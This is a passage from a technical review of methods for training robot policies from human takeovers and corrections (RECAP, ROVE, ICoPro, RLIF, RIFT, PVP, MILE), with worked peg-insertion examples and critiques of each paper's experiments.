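During fine-tuning on a task, $N$ is 50, which is one second of motion. Actions above a threshold get the label "Advantage: positive" and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The threshold usually makes about 40% of the robot's own attempts positive. The VLA trains by imitation on all the data, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is working, the label is always positive.

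RECAP keeps bad actions in the training set, so the model learns which actions go with a negative label. Filtering would remove those actions, and weighting would reduce their influence. On a T-shirt folding task, RECAP completed far more folds per hour than a version trained on the same data with advantage weighting.

Training also hides the label 30% of the time, so the model learns to act without it. The difference between the labelled and unlabelled versions then shows which way "better" lies, and the robot can go further in that direction by sampling from

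$$\hat\pi(a|o)\propto\pi(a|o)\left(\frac{\pi(a|I,o)}{\pi(a|o)}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $I$ is the positive label. Setting $\beta=1$ gives the policy with the positive label, and larger values exaggerate the difference. Amin and colleagues sometimes use values from 1.5 to 2.5, and warn that high settings can make the robot's motions too aggressive.

### Corrections that RECAP labels positive regardless

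Suppose the value network gives the same expected step counts for the peg attempt as the reference policy did: 18 from the jam, 15 from the overshoot and 8 from the handback. The advantage over her first eight actions is $-8-15+18=-5$, so they wasted five steps. Over the last seven it is $-7-8+15=0$. A suitable threshold would label the overshoot negative and the return to the hole positive.

RECAP labels every human correction positive, whatever the value network predicts. The paper calls this choice reasonable on the assumption that "human experts always provide good corrective actions". It later acknowledges that even expert operators cannot guarantee consistent corrections, and that corrections mostly fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find alone. The robot learns finer points, such as speed, from its own attempts, which the value network does evaluate.

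After training on robot data, the policy made more than twice as many espressos per hour and folded more than twice as much varied laundry, and it failed about half as often. For the espresso task, the team collected 414 unassisted attempts and 429 with corrections. On box assembly, each of two rounds used 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with corrections. Output fell after the first round but rose to about twice its starting level after the second.

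However, none of these experiments compares forced labels with estimated ones, so they do not show that the forcing helped. Amin and colleagues say only that they found it useful. In the T-shirt task, output rose by 50% with two rounds of 300 attempts and no corrections, which suggests that much of the gain comes from the value labels on the robot's own attempts.

*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to a Unitree G1 humanoid that restocked bags of chips in a replica shop, and also labelled every correction positive. The policy trained on demonstrations alone succeeded in 16 of 50 attempts. It succeeded in 21 after one round of RECAP and 11 after a second. The difference between 16 and 21 could easily be due to chance, and the drop from 21 to 11 is borderline ($p\approx 0.05$).

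Sala Sisó and colleagues blame the drop on the robot's own attempts, which came to outweigh the demonstrations and narrowed what the policy could do. They did not test whether the corrections contributed. Their 116 unassisted attempts included only 41 successes, so the value network had far less to learn from than Physical Intelligence's.

### ROVE: judging corrections like any other data

*ROVE*, from XPENG Robotics and three universities, uses the same kind of text label but also uses the critic to evaluate the corrections. It first marks the point $t_r$ in each takeover where the operator's hesitant *adaptation stage* ends.

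The reward is −1 per step and 0 at success, as in RECAP, with a penalty of −500 when an unassisted attempt fails. ROVE adds the same penalty at $t_r$. The robot's mistake and the operator's fumbling come before $t_r$, so their returns include the penalty, while the later steps lead to success without it. In the peg attempt, the penalty would fall at about step 57, so the drift, the jam and the overshoot would get low values and the move back to the hole would get a high one.

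The penalty could also go at the start of the takeover, but the fumbling would then be followed only by success and would look like part of a good recovery. The paper tested this on a whiteboard-erasing task with 20 attempts per policy:

| Setting | Successes |
|---|---|
| Penalty after adaptation, 16-step advantage | 16 of 20 |
| Penalty after adaptation, 50-step advantage | 13 of 20 |
| Penalty at the start of the takeover, 50-step advantage | 10 of 20 |

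Moving the penalty alone accounts for three of the six lost successes. The longer advantage window, which blurs short recoveries, accounts for the other three. With 20 attempts per row, a difference of three is weak evidence, though the results fall in the expected order.

ROVE's critic also aims higher than an average. In a dataset full of failures and clumsy takeovers, the average outcome from a state can be much worse than the best outcome anyone achieved from it. ROVE therefore fits its critic with an *expectile* loss,

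$$\mathcal{L}_V=\big|\tau-\mathbf{1}[\hat V_t-V(s_t)<0]\big|\,\big(\hat V_t-V(s_t)\big)^2,\qquad \tau=0.7,$$

where $\hat V_t$ is the reward over the next 16 steps plus the critic's value at the end of them. Outcomes better than the estimate count 0.7 and worse ones 0.3. If half the recordings from some state finish in 20 steps and half in 60, the average value is −40, and the expectile is −32. An action that is merely typical no longer looks like an improvement, because the critic compares it with what the better attempts managed. (Q-OIL's "optimism" is something else, a bonus that makes the human's actions look better.)

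The critic estimates only the value of states, so it can also learn from videos of people doing the task with their own hands, which contain no robot actions. The team recorded 180 such videos for each task, half of them failures. ROVE then labels the top 30% of all 16-step action sequences by advantage as positive, whether they come from human corrections or from the robot's own actions.

The two tasks were erasing a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster. Each round of training added 69 to 104 episodes to about 220 demonstrations. Over three rounds, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard (20 attempts) and from 57% to 87% on the toaster (30 attempts). These gains are probably real ($p\approx0.05$ and $p\approx0.02$). ROVE also had a higher average success rate than HG-DAgger, RECAP and a filtering method that trained only on high-advantage segments.

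The comparison with RECAP is not fully direct. The RECAP baseline used ROVE's reward labels, including the penalty at $t_r$, and marked only the steps after adaptation as positive, so it was already protected from the worst of the fumbling. It also used a different critic. The paper attributes the gap to both differences together.

### Should corrections count as good by default?

None of these papers settles the question by training the same model twice on the same data, once with every correction labelled good and once with the critic's labels. The indirect evidence is mixed.

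One argument for RECAP's rule of labelling human corrections as good is that the critic is least reliable in the states where takeovers happen, because the robot rarely gets out of them by itself. If the critic wrongly labels a rare recovery as bad, the policy learns to avoid its only example of how to escape. For example, an undertrained critic might reject lifting a jammed peg, since this moves the peg away from the hole. Labelling a hesitant recovery as good usually does less harm than losing it, at least when the operator is skilled.

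Nearly a third of the takeover segments that Teegavarapu and colleagues scored set the robot back, and forced labels would train the policy to treat all of them as good. HG-DAgger's poor results on the humanoid are also evidence against forcing the labels.

The default therefore seems to suit skilled operators with a good interface and a critic trained on few successes. Clumsy takeovers are a reason to drop it, starting with the adaptation stage, which a trainer can cut without relying on the critic. Once the robot regularly succeeds, the critic can judge the rest of each takeover. It helps to watch a few dozen of the corrections the critic rejects before training on its labels. If most of them show sensible recoveries, the critic is not ready to label the data.

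### When the reward is wrong as well

In all these methods the reward overrules the human, so a faulty reward produces a faulty policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) assumes that both the human's corrections and the reward are imperfect, and uses each to repair the other. In its method, ICoPro, a person watches a short recording of the agent instead of taking control, picks a moment where it acted badly, if there is one, and names a better action.

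The agent cycles through three phases. It first collects experience and labels. It then trains on the labels alone until its preferred actions match a set proportion of them. In the last phase it learns from the reward while continuing to train on the labels. Both of the later phases use a *margin loss*,

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a^L)}\Big[\max_a\big(Q(s,a)+\ell(a^L,a)\big)-Q(s,a^L)\Big],$$

where $a^L$ is the labelled action and $\ell$ is 0 for that action and a constant $C$ for every other. If $C=0.05$, the critic gives the labelled action 0.60 and its highest-rated alternative 0.70, the loss is 0.15. It reaches zero when the labelled action leads every alternative by at least 0.05.

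Training on the reward pulls the same value estimates toward the returns that the agent actually gets, and the weight on the labels limits how far they can counteract this. In a simplified case with one squared error for each of two actions and a margin loss of weight $w$, the labels can shift the gap between the two actions by at most $w$. If the reward puts the labelled action further behind than that, the other action keeps the higher value. A small $w$ therefore suits a good reward with a poor labeller, and a large $w$ suits a poor reward with a good labeller.

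ICoPro also generates labels itself to save the person's time. On states that nobody has labelled, it applies the margin loss to the action that an older copy of the critic rates highest. This steadies training but also reinforces any mistakes in the older copy for a while.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on Atari games and simulated highway driving, with rewards and labels of varying quality. They report that it needed less experience than the baselines to match what people wanted, and that the reward made up for faulty labels. Because the method chooses among a finite set of actions, a robot arm with continuous movements would need a version that samples candidate actions.

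These methods rely on the task reward and the human making mistakes in different situations. That assumption could fail on a robot. If the success classifier and the operator use the same camera view, and a peg leaning on the rim looks from that angle as if it is in the hole, both will label the attempt a success.

### What a reward costs

The task reward must be accurate if it is to overrule the human. On real robots, it usually comes from an image classifier or a person who marks each attempt. A classifier that checks every step has many chances to be wrong. If it raises a false alarm on 1% of steps, 63% of unsuccessful 100-step attempts will contain at least one false reward. If the false alarms come mostly from a peg resting on the rim, the critic will learn to assign that position a high value and will then overrule an operator who correctly lifts the peg off. Having a person mark each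 attempt once, at the end, as in RECAP, avoids most of these errors but requires that person's attention.

The reward also has to cover the whole job. Sala Sisó and colleagues' humanoid could restock up to four bags in a row before RECAP training but only one afterwards. The value network gave a finished placement a higher value than the poses on the way back to the start. Returning for the next bag therefore lowered the estimated value, and the policy stopped doing it. The team instead used a separate command to send the robot back to its starting pose.

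These methods also take robot time. The 10,000 steps of a Q-OIL run take only about 17 minutes at ten steps a second, but somebody has to reset the scene by hand after every attempt. The numbers are larger for VLAs. RECAP used hundreds of attempts per task, on top of pretraining on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. ROVE used about 230 to 270 new episodes per task and eight GPUs for each round of training. The restocking project used less, about 57 minutes of unassisted robot operation and a single GPU, and showed no gain that could be confirmed in its 50 test attempts.

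## Learning from the moment of takeover when there is no task reward

Many robot training setups have no success classifier and nobody to label attempts, so they have no task reward to show that an operator's correction was poor. They can still record when the operator took over. Luo and colleagues' RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) derives its reward only from the timing of these takeovers, on the premise that people notice a mistake more easily than they correct it.

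Earlier results give the premise some support. People watching Wang, Wang and colleagues' scripted arm missed few of its failures, whereas the corrections in Teegavarapu and colleagues' simulator were often no better than the actions they replaced. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that operators are better at noticing failures than at correcting them.

### A takeover as a penalty

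RLIF leaves the reinforcement learning algorithm alone and changes only the rewards in its data:

1. The trainer fills the replay buffer with a few recorded attempts, with a reward of 0 at every step.
2. The robot runs its policy, and the operator takes over whenever it seems to be doing badly.
3. The transition just before the takeover gets a reward of −1. Every other transition gets 0, including the corrections.
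4. An off-policy learner trains on everything and maximises the discounted sum, which means avoiding takeovers. Luo and colleagues used RLPD.
5. The robot collects more data with the new policy.

In the peg example, step 49 receives the reward of −1. With a discount of 0.99 and no further takeover in the attempt, pressing on the rim at step 40 has a value of −0.91, and the drift at step 30 has a value of −0.83. A clean descent has a value of 0. The critic can therefore learn that the drift was a mistake, which HG-DAgger never learns.

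The operator's push past the hole and a direct move to the hole both get a reward of 0, so RLIF neither encourages nor discourages the policy from copying the overshoot. The reward also doesn't encourage the robot to finish quickly, or at all, unless the operator takes over when it takes too long.

The method therefore relies on when the person takes over rather than on the corrections themselves. Luo and colleagues assume that a person is more likely to take over when the robot acts badly, and that a takeover is evidence that the steps just before it were bad.

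### What the theory promises

Their analysis separates the operator's eye from her hand. A reference policy with value $V^{\text{ref}}$ stands for her judgement, and another policy with value $V^{\text{exp}}$ stands for what she can do herself. She usually takes over when the robot's action is worse than hers by more than a margin $\delta$. The policy $\tilde\pi$ that best avoids takeovers then satisfies

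$$V^{*}-V^{\tilde\pi}\ \le\ \min\big\{V^{*}-V^{\text{ref}},\ V^{*}-V^{\text{exp}}\big\}+\frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $V^*$ is the value of the best policy and $\epsilon$ measures how often the learned policy disagrees with the operator's two policies (the larger of the two rates). The bound for DAgger is the same, but with only $V^{*}-V^{\text{exp}}$ in place of the minimum. Copying ties the robot to the operator's hand, while RLIF ties it to her hand or her eye, whichever is better.

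For example, suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, so a perfect policy has a value of at most 100. Suppose also that the policy behind the operator's decisions to intervene has a value 1 below that of the best policy, and the policy she follows once in control has a value 3 below it. With $\delta=0.02$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, the last term is 1, so RLIF falls at most 2 short of the best policy and DAgger at most 4.

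The gap between the operator's control and her judgement can't be made much larger in this example, because Luo and colleagues also assume that her own policy would not provoke a takeover. Each of her actions therefore loses at most $\delta$ by her own judgement, so her control can fall behind her judgement by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 here. A much clumsier operator requires a larger $\delta$, which also increases the last term. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but they compare upper limits on the two losses, which does not show which loss is smaller in a given case. The result is best read as an explanation of why good judgement can make up for moderately poor control.

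### Correctors of different skill

The experiments go much further than the theory. Luo and colleagues simulated correctors of several skill levels on three standard tasks: turning a pen in a robotic hand, making a two-legged walker move forward, and making a one-legged hopper move forward. Each corrector acted with a policy of the stated skill, but a separate critic, trained on near-expert data, decided when to take over. Scores for the pen are success rates. Scores for the walker and hopper are percentages of a reference score, so they can exceed 100. The last column shows results for behaviour cloning without corrections.

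| Task | Corrector's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | HG-DAgger | Cloning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 54 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 54 |
| Walker | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 44 |
| Walker | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 44 |
| Hopper | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 | 65 |
| Hopper | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 65 |

With the weakest correctors, copying the corrections (the HG-DAgger column) did worse than cloning without any corrections on all three tasks, while RLIF's scores barely fell on the walker and the hopper. The walker results also show that RLIF learned from the timing of the takeovers. When takeovers came at random, its score with the weak corrector fell from 103 to 19, about the same as HG-DAgger's with random takeovers (20).

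Two details of the set-up somewhat favour RLIF. HG-DAgger's corrector took over when her action differed enough from the robot's, so a poor corrector also timed her takeovers poorly, whereas RLIF's corrector took over based on a near-expert's judgement. The replay buffer also started with 10 to 50 trajectories from an expert dataset, whatever the corrector's skill. On the hopper, RLIF scored 75 with the weakest corrector even when takeovers were random. A robot can't learn to hop from a random signal, so part of the score probably came from that initial data. RLIF would probably do worse if the initial demonstrations were as poor as the corrections.

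Knowing when to intervene matters more than making good corrections. On the walker task, Luo and colleagues kept the same weak corrector but used worse critics to decide when it took over. RLIF's score fell from 103 with a near-expert critic to 67 with a mediocre one and 34 with a very poor one. That last score is below the 44 from cloning alone, although both numbers vary a lot between runs. An operator who can neither do the task nor tell when it is going wrong may be worse than no operator.

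A person supervised the tests on a real arm. The replay buffer began with five suboptimal attempts, and each attempt lasted at most five seconds. The peg-insertion policy reached 100% success after six rounds, or 20 minutes including resets, and a cloth-unfolding policy reached 95% after seven. Each success rate comes from 20 test attempts, so the true rate for the peg could be as low as about 84%. These results show that the timing of human interventions can be good enough for RLIF to learn short tasks. The hardware tests did not vary the operator's skill, so how well RLIF copes with poor operators on a real robot remains untested here.

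### Policies that avoid takeovers without doing the task

Suppose the robot holds the peg steady just above the hole and never lowers it. With a sparse task reward and a discount of 0.99, each step of waiting reduces value by about 0.01. An operator who tolerates a loss of up to 0.02 per action never takes over, so the robot never finishes. This is consistent with the RLIF bound, whose last term is 2 when $\delta=0.02$ and $\epsilon=1$, twice the largest possible task reward.

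Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) make this their main objection to RLIF in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. They work with emergency stops, in which a supervisor ends the attempt without supplying corrections. Their leading example is Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a spacecraft must touch down on a pad. The supervisor stops any lander that descends too fast near the ground, so RLIF learns to avoid being stopped by staying away from the ground, and it never lands.

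Their geometric argument starts with a lander that makes one decision: whether to land, hover or crash. A policy is three probabilities that add up to 1, so every possible policy is a point in a triangle. If the supervisor stops only crashes, the takeover rate is the probability of crashing, which is zero along the whole edge between "always land" and "always hover". If the supervisor also stops hovering, the takeover rate is zero only at the "always land" corner.

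A longer task works the same way. In place of three probabilities, a policy has a discounted frequency $d(s,a)$ for each state and action, which is how often it ends up doing $a$ in $s$. The set $\mathcal D$ of all achievable frequencies is a solid with flat sides, a many-dimensional relative of the triangle. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the probability of a takeover, the policies with the fewest takeovers are

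$$\mathcal D_{\min}=\arg\min_{d\in\mathcal D}\ \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

The sum is linear in $d$, so the points that minimize it always form a corner, an edge or a larger face of the solid. Pronovost and colleagues call a takeover strategy *informative* if all policies on that face earn nearly the same true reward. The face is a single point if the supervisor stops every departure from the best policy, but it is huge and includes many useless policies if the supervisor stops only one dangerous action. In that case, the takeovers give the learner no basis for choosing among the policies on the face.

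RLIF does choose one of the takeover-free policies, though by accident. Its learner adds a small bonus for varied behaviour, and Pronovost and colleagues show that, as the weight on this bonus shrinks, RLIF amounts to maximising variety among those policies with no other reward. In the lander example, it would land half the time and hover half the time. The real lander does worse, probably because staying high avoids the risk of descending too fast.

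How much this matters on a robot arm depends on the operator. A safety driver who brakes only before collisions is like the lander's supervisor. But Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people who supervise an arm tend to step in after progress stalls, and such an operator would take over if the arm left the peg hovering. That may be why RLIF worked on the real arm, where each attempt lasted only five seconds and the operator stepped in whenever the policy seemed to do badly. A trainer who uses RLIF should therefore tell operators to take over when the robot does nothing, as well as when it does something wrong. Penalising attempts that run out of time would have the same effect, but it would bring back a task reward, because someone would have to judge which attempts succeeded.

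### RIFT: staying close to an earlier policy

Pronovost and colleagues' remedy, RIFT (residual intervention fine-tuning), breaks the tie with a policy the trainer already has. The prior policy $\pi_0$ usually comes from behaviour cloning and knows roughly what the task is. RIFT maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big)\Big],$$

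so the policy pays for takeovers and also, at a rate set by $\omega$, for every departure from the prior. Among policies that avoid takeovers equally well, it prefers the one most like the prior. The table shows the one-decision lander with very small weights on the variety bonus and on the prior.

| Policy | Land | Hover | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| RLIF | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
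| RIFT | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

RIFT removes the crashes and keeps the prior's six-to-one ratio of landing to hovering. The prior therefore takes the place of a task reward. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, in the limit of small $\omega$, RIFT solves a reinforcement learning problem over the takeover-free policies with $\log\pi_0(a|s)$ as the reward.

They also prove that RIFT never has a higher takeover rate than the prior, and has a lower one unless the prior is already at the minimum. Plain RLIF has no such guarantee, because too large a bonus for variety can raise the rate. RIFT's guarantee does not cover finishing the task, and no rule for choosing a policy from the face could guarantee that, because for any choice there is some task on which another policy would have been better.

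In practice RIFT runs like RLIF, with a reward of −1 for a stop and 0 otherwise, and an off-policy algorithm called residual Q-learning that needs the prior's action probabilities but not the reward the prior was trained on. Pronovost and colleagues report three adjustments that anyone reimplementing it will need:

- After a stop, the critic's target still includes the value of the next state, $-1+\gamma V(s')$. If the learner treats the stop as the end of the world, that alone teaches it to avoid stops at any cost and wipes out the effect of the prior. This happened even when the stop carried no penalty.
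- The learner keeps the policy frozen for the first 200,000 of 2.5 million steps (400,000 on two harder tasks), so that the critic can settle.
- A narrow normal distribution around the prior's preferred action, with a standard deviation of 0.05, replaces the prior's own distribution, which made training unstable.

With the third adjustment, the pull toward the prior becomes a penalty of $\frac{\omega}{2\sigma^2}\|a-\pi_0(s)\|^2$, or $0.2\,\|a-\pi_0(s)\|^2$ for the default $\omega=0.001$. An action that departs from the prior by 0.5 is penalized by 0.05, so about twenty such steps add up to the penalty for one takeover. SiLRI uses a similar squared penalty to keep the policy close to the human's actions. RIFT instead keeps the policy close to the robot's own earlier policy and never uses the human's actions as a target, so it doesn't learn to imitate clumsy corrections.

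The experiments simulate Lunar Lander, a running "cheetah" and a two-legged walker, with an optimal policy as the supervisor. The supervisor stops the robot when its action is worse than the best one by more than a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the supervisor more lenient and the stops less informative. RLIF did well with strict supervisors and got worse as they became more lenient. RIFT improved on the prior across the whole range, and its lead was largest with lenient supervisors and good priors. On the cheetah, RLIF learned to bounce while creeping forward.

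Pronovost and colleagues then ran experiments on Lunar Lander that violated their own assumptions, with stops that came late, did not come, or came for no reason. The table gives success rates after training.

| Fault in the stops | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62–0.66 | 0.99 |
| 8 steps late | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 20 steps late | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 steps late | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Supervisor misses 80% of the moments to stop | 0.31 | 0.99 |
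| Supervisor misses 99% of them | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Needless stop in 90% of good attempts | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Needless stop in 99% of good attempts | 0.59 | 0.61 |

RLIF's figures have confidence intervals of up to ±0.27, so only its collapse at long delays and the overall gap are clear. Missed stops do RIFT little harm because they only shrink the average penalty. Needless stops do more harm because they end the attempt before the learner can see what comes next.

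RIFT still succeeds 99% of the time when every stop comes 64 steps late, so it can't be getting much detail from the stops. The prior probably already contained most of the skill and needed only a small push away from its worst behaviors. If so, the method is more useful to people who already have a decent cloned policy. Pronovost and colleagues tested this with a prior trained only to avoid stops. It landed in nearly half its attempts, and RIFT barely changed it, since that prior contained no information beyond the stops.

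They also made the supervisor overcautious, so it stopped descents at speeds an expert would use. RIFT learned to approach more slowly than the expert or the prior, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. RLIF again stayed in the air.

The comparison is slightly unfair to RLIF, because its original version also had demonstrations and the operator's corrections in the replay buffer. Landing and hovering would still both earn 0 with this data, but it would give the critic evidence that landing is safe. Pronovost and colleagues used no human operators in their experiments because, they say, they could not control the takeovers precisely enough with people, so how RIFT handles real operators is still unknown.

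### Proxy Value Propagation: trusting the corrections after all

A robot without a task reward can also take its values straight from what the human did. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, do this with a method called PVP. While the human is in control, the system also records the action the robot would have taken. PVP then fits the critic so that the human's action $a_h$ has a value of +1 and the robot's overruled action $a_n$ has a value of −1:

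$$\mathcal L_Q=\mathbb E_{D_h}\Big[\big(Q(s,a_h)-1\big)^2+\big(Q(s,a_n)+1\big)^2\Big]+\mathbb E_{D_h\cup D_n}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}\bar Q(s',a')\big)^2\Big].$$

The second term is the usual critic update without the reward, and it spreads these values to the steps nobody corrected. $D_h$ holds the steps under human control, $D_n$ holds the robot's own steps, and each batch takes half its samples from each.

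Giving a reward of +1 for each human step would be simpler, but Peng and colleagues found that the policy then learned nothing useful. It earned the most reward by constantly misbehaving so that the human kept control, a problem that Q-OIL's second critic prevents. Giving the overruled action a reward of −1 isn't possible because the robot never carried it out, so the state it would have led to is unknown.

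PVP and RLIF assign blame in opposite places. The table applies both to the peg attempt with a discount of 0.99, assuming that the robot would have chosen to lower the peg at step 54, when it was right above the hole.

| Action | RLIF | PVP |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's drift at step 30 | −0.83 | 0.82 |
| Robot's pressing on the rim at step 49 | −1 | 0.99 |
| Operator's push past the hole at step 54 | 0 | 1 |
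| Robot's overruled choice at step 54, lowering the peg | no value | −1 |

In the last two rows, PVP assigns the highest value to the operator's mistake and the lowest to the action that would have seated the peg, because it treats every correction as good. A task reward could correct these values, but PVP doesn't use one.

The top two rows show a subtler weakness. The jam leads to a state where the human's action is worth 1, so the second term of the loss passes a high value back to the jam and the drift. A policy that has seen the human move past step 30 should still not drift, because the human's action there is worth more, at 1. But where the human has never acted, a successful attempt without help contains no positive label, and the critic could in principle come to prefer the route that ends in a takeover. PVP therefore depends on demonstrations that cover the ordinary course of the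 task. Peng and colleagues advised their participants to keep full control for the first one or two episodes, which would help.

Peng and colleagues tested PVP mostly in simulated driving, with real people at the controls. On the MetaDrive driving benchmark, after 40,000 steps of which people controlled 14,600, PVP reached the destination in 86% of test drives. Intervention Weighted Regression did so in 47% and HG-DAgger in 5%, with 36,000 to 39,000 human steps each. Without the spreading term, PVP's success rate was only 22%. In the CARLA driving simulator, PVP succeeded in 73% of drives and Intervention Weighted Regression in 60%. Peng and colleagues report the best saved version of each policy and ran the competing methods fewer times than PVP, so the gap in CARLA is less certain than the larger one on MetaDrive.

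These were nearly ideal correctors. All five participants held driving licences, had played video games, and completed at least ten successful practice episodes with every device in every environment. Human driving in MetaDrive succeeded 97% of the time. Peng and colleagues list the assumption that people always demonstrate the desired actions among the method's limitations. They also bound how often the human and robot together will do something the human does not want *during* training:

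$$\text{discounted violations}\ \le\ \frac{\kappa+\epsilon_h\,\psi}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\kappa$ is the rate at which the human fails to step in when she should, $\epsilon_h$ is the rate at which her own actions are wrong, and $\psi$ is the share of steps she controls. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\kappa=0.02$, $\epsilon_h=0.05$ and $\psi=0.37$, the bound is 3.9 out of a possible 100. It is a statement about safety while she is watching, and it gives no guarantee for the policy that learns from her mistakes.

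*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) is a follow-up that applies PVP to physical robots. The new method, PVP4Real, relies more on the human's actions than PVP does, because it adds a behaviour-cloning term on the corrections and explicitly assumes that human actions are optimal. A four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot learned to follow a person, and the wheeled one also learned to drive along a corridor from camera images. Each training session took 2,000 steps, about seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes. In the corridor, PVP4Real avoided a walking person in 90% of 20 trials and stopped for a sudden obstacle in all of them. Behaviour cloning with a similar amount of human data achieved 45% and 60%. The hardware tests did not compare PVP4Real with any other takeover method, and steering a robot with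 two speed commands is much easier than guiding a peg with a 3D mouse.

PVP is a reasonable choice when people can do the task well through the available controls, as with driving. For a contact-rich task with a clumsy interface, it has HG-DAgger's weakness and makes it worse, because it also penalizes the action the robot would have taken.

### MILE: learning from the steps nobody corrected

RLIF and RIFT treat a step without a takeover as neutral. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) argue that such a step is also evidence, since an operator who lets the robot continue probably thinks its actions are good enough. Their method, MILE (model-based intervention learning), turns this into a formula for the decision to take over, then adjusts the policy until the formula fits what the operator did.

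The model has three ingredients. The operator has her own policy $\pi_h$, under which better actions are exponentially more likely. She has a *mental model* $\hat\pi$ of what the robot is about to do, because she must decide before she sees its next action. And taking over costs her some effort, $c$. She steps in if her own action seems better than the one she expects from the robot by more than $c$, give or take some randomness:

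$$p(\text{takeover}\,|\,s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_h}\Big[\Phi\Big(\mathbb E_{a'\sim\hat\pi}\big[\ln\pi_h(a|s)-\ln\pi_h(a'|s)\big]-c\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference into a probability. If actions are chosen with probability proportional to $\exp Q$, the difference between two actions' log-probabilities equals the difference between their Q-values. MILE can therefore estimate how much better one action is than another without learning a critic.

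Suppose the peg is on the rim, the operator expects the robot to press down, and $c=1$. If her policy lifts with probability 0.8 and presses with probability 0.2, the log-probability of lifting is higher by $\ln 4\approx 1.39$, and the formula gives a 55% chance of a takeover at each step. If she considers the two equally good, the chance is 16%. The probability that the robot presses for ten steps without a takeover is about 0.03% if she prefers lifting this strongly and 18% if she has no preference. Ten such steps are therefore strong evidence that she doesn't mind the pressing.

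Training fits two networks together, the mental model and the robot's policy, which also stands in for $\pi_h$. The loss gives equal weight to a classification loss and an imitation loss. At every step, the classification loss compares the predicted probability of a takeover with whether the operator took over. The imitation loss trains the policy to copy her actions where she did. When she intervenes, the policy learns to rate the robot's expected action lower. When she doesn't, it learns that this action was acceptable, without having to copy it exactly. Sirius and Intervention Weighted Regression instead copy the actions from such steps, with fixed weights.

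Korkmaz and Bıyık compared MILE with RLIF, HG-DAgger, Intervention Weighted Regression and Sirius on Lunar Lander and three simulated arm tasks. All methods started from the same weak policy and received roughly the same number of human steps, which came from 15 episodes on the arm tasks. MILE did best or tied for best on all four tasks. It tied with the three imitation methods on Lunar Lander and with RLIF on peg insertion. When the robot trained after every episode on drawer opening and peg insertion, MILE took at most ten episodes to match the expert who supplied the corrections and then surpassed her, while the other methods mostly fell short.

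The simulated expert in these tests used MILE's own formula to decide when to take over. No other method's assumptions matched the data exactly, so the results show how well MILE performs when its model of the operator is right. The small datasets also put RLIF at a disadvantage, since it trained on 500 episodes in its own simulations.

Tests with people are therefore more informative. A six-jointed arm learned to put an octagonal block through a matching hole while a person corrected it with a game controller. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each, while the imitation methods hardly improved. The test did not include RLIF. In a separate study, ten participants supervised the same task and took over on roughly 30 to 40% of steps. MILE's model predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds, and better than always guessing "no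 takeover".

MILE only partly handles imperfect correctors. Its imitation part still copies poor actions such as the push past the hole, just as HG-DAgger does. The effort $c$ and the spread of the normal distribution also need tuning for each task, because log-probabilities differ in scale between policies. Korkmaz and Bıyık used values of $c$ from 3 on Lunar Lander to 150 on a button-pressing task.

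The model also assumes that the operator decides from the current state alone and accurately predicts what the robot will do. The peg operator waited from step 40 to step 49 to see whether the peg would slip in, and MILE would count those ten steps as approval of pressing on the rim. Korkmaz and Bıyık list such waiting as a limitation and suggest tracking the operator's beliefs over time. A simpler precaution, which they did not test, is to leave the last second or two before each takeover out of the classification loss, as Sirius leaves them out of its imitation data.

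## Allowing for late takeovers

Leaving the last second or two before a takeover out of the training data still gives the learner no example of what the robot should have done then. Filtering and weighting can't supply one, because even if a late operator's corrections are flawless, they start after that point.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) reports that the person supervising a simulated car sometimes failed to react, sometimes waited to see whether the car would recover, and sometimes took over too late to prevent a crash.

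They measured the effect of delayed takeovers by training a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size. The same expert policy supplied the corrections in all three, but the datasets differed in how much error the robot could accumulate before the expert took over.

| Average delay | Reward (± one standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Low | 4165 ± 194 |
| Medium | 3714 ± 310 |
| High | 3343 ± 323 |

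The longest delays cost a fifth of the reward, although the corrector was equally skilled throughout.

### A mistake ten steps before the takeover

In a simpler version of the peg attempt, the robot approaches correctly until step 40, when it lowers the peg 4 mm to the right of the hole. It then presses on the rim for nine steps. The operator takes over at step 50 and seats the peg with no wasted movement. The robot's only real mistake came ten steps before the takeover.

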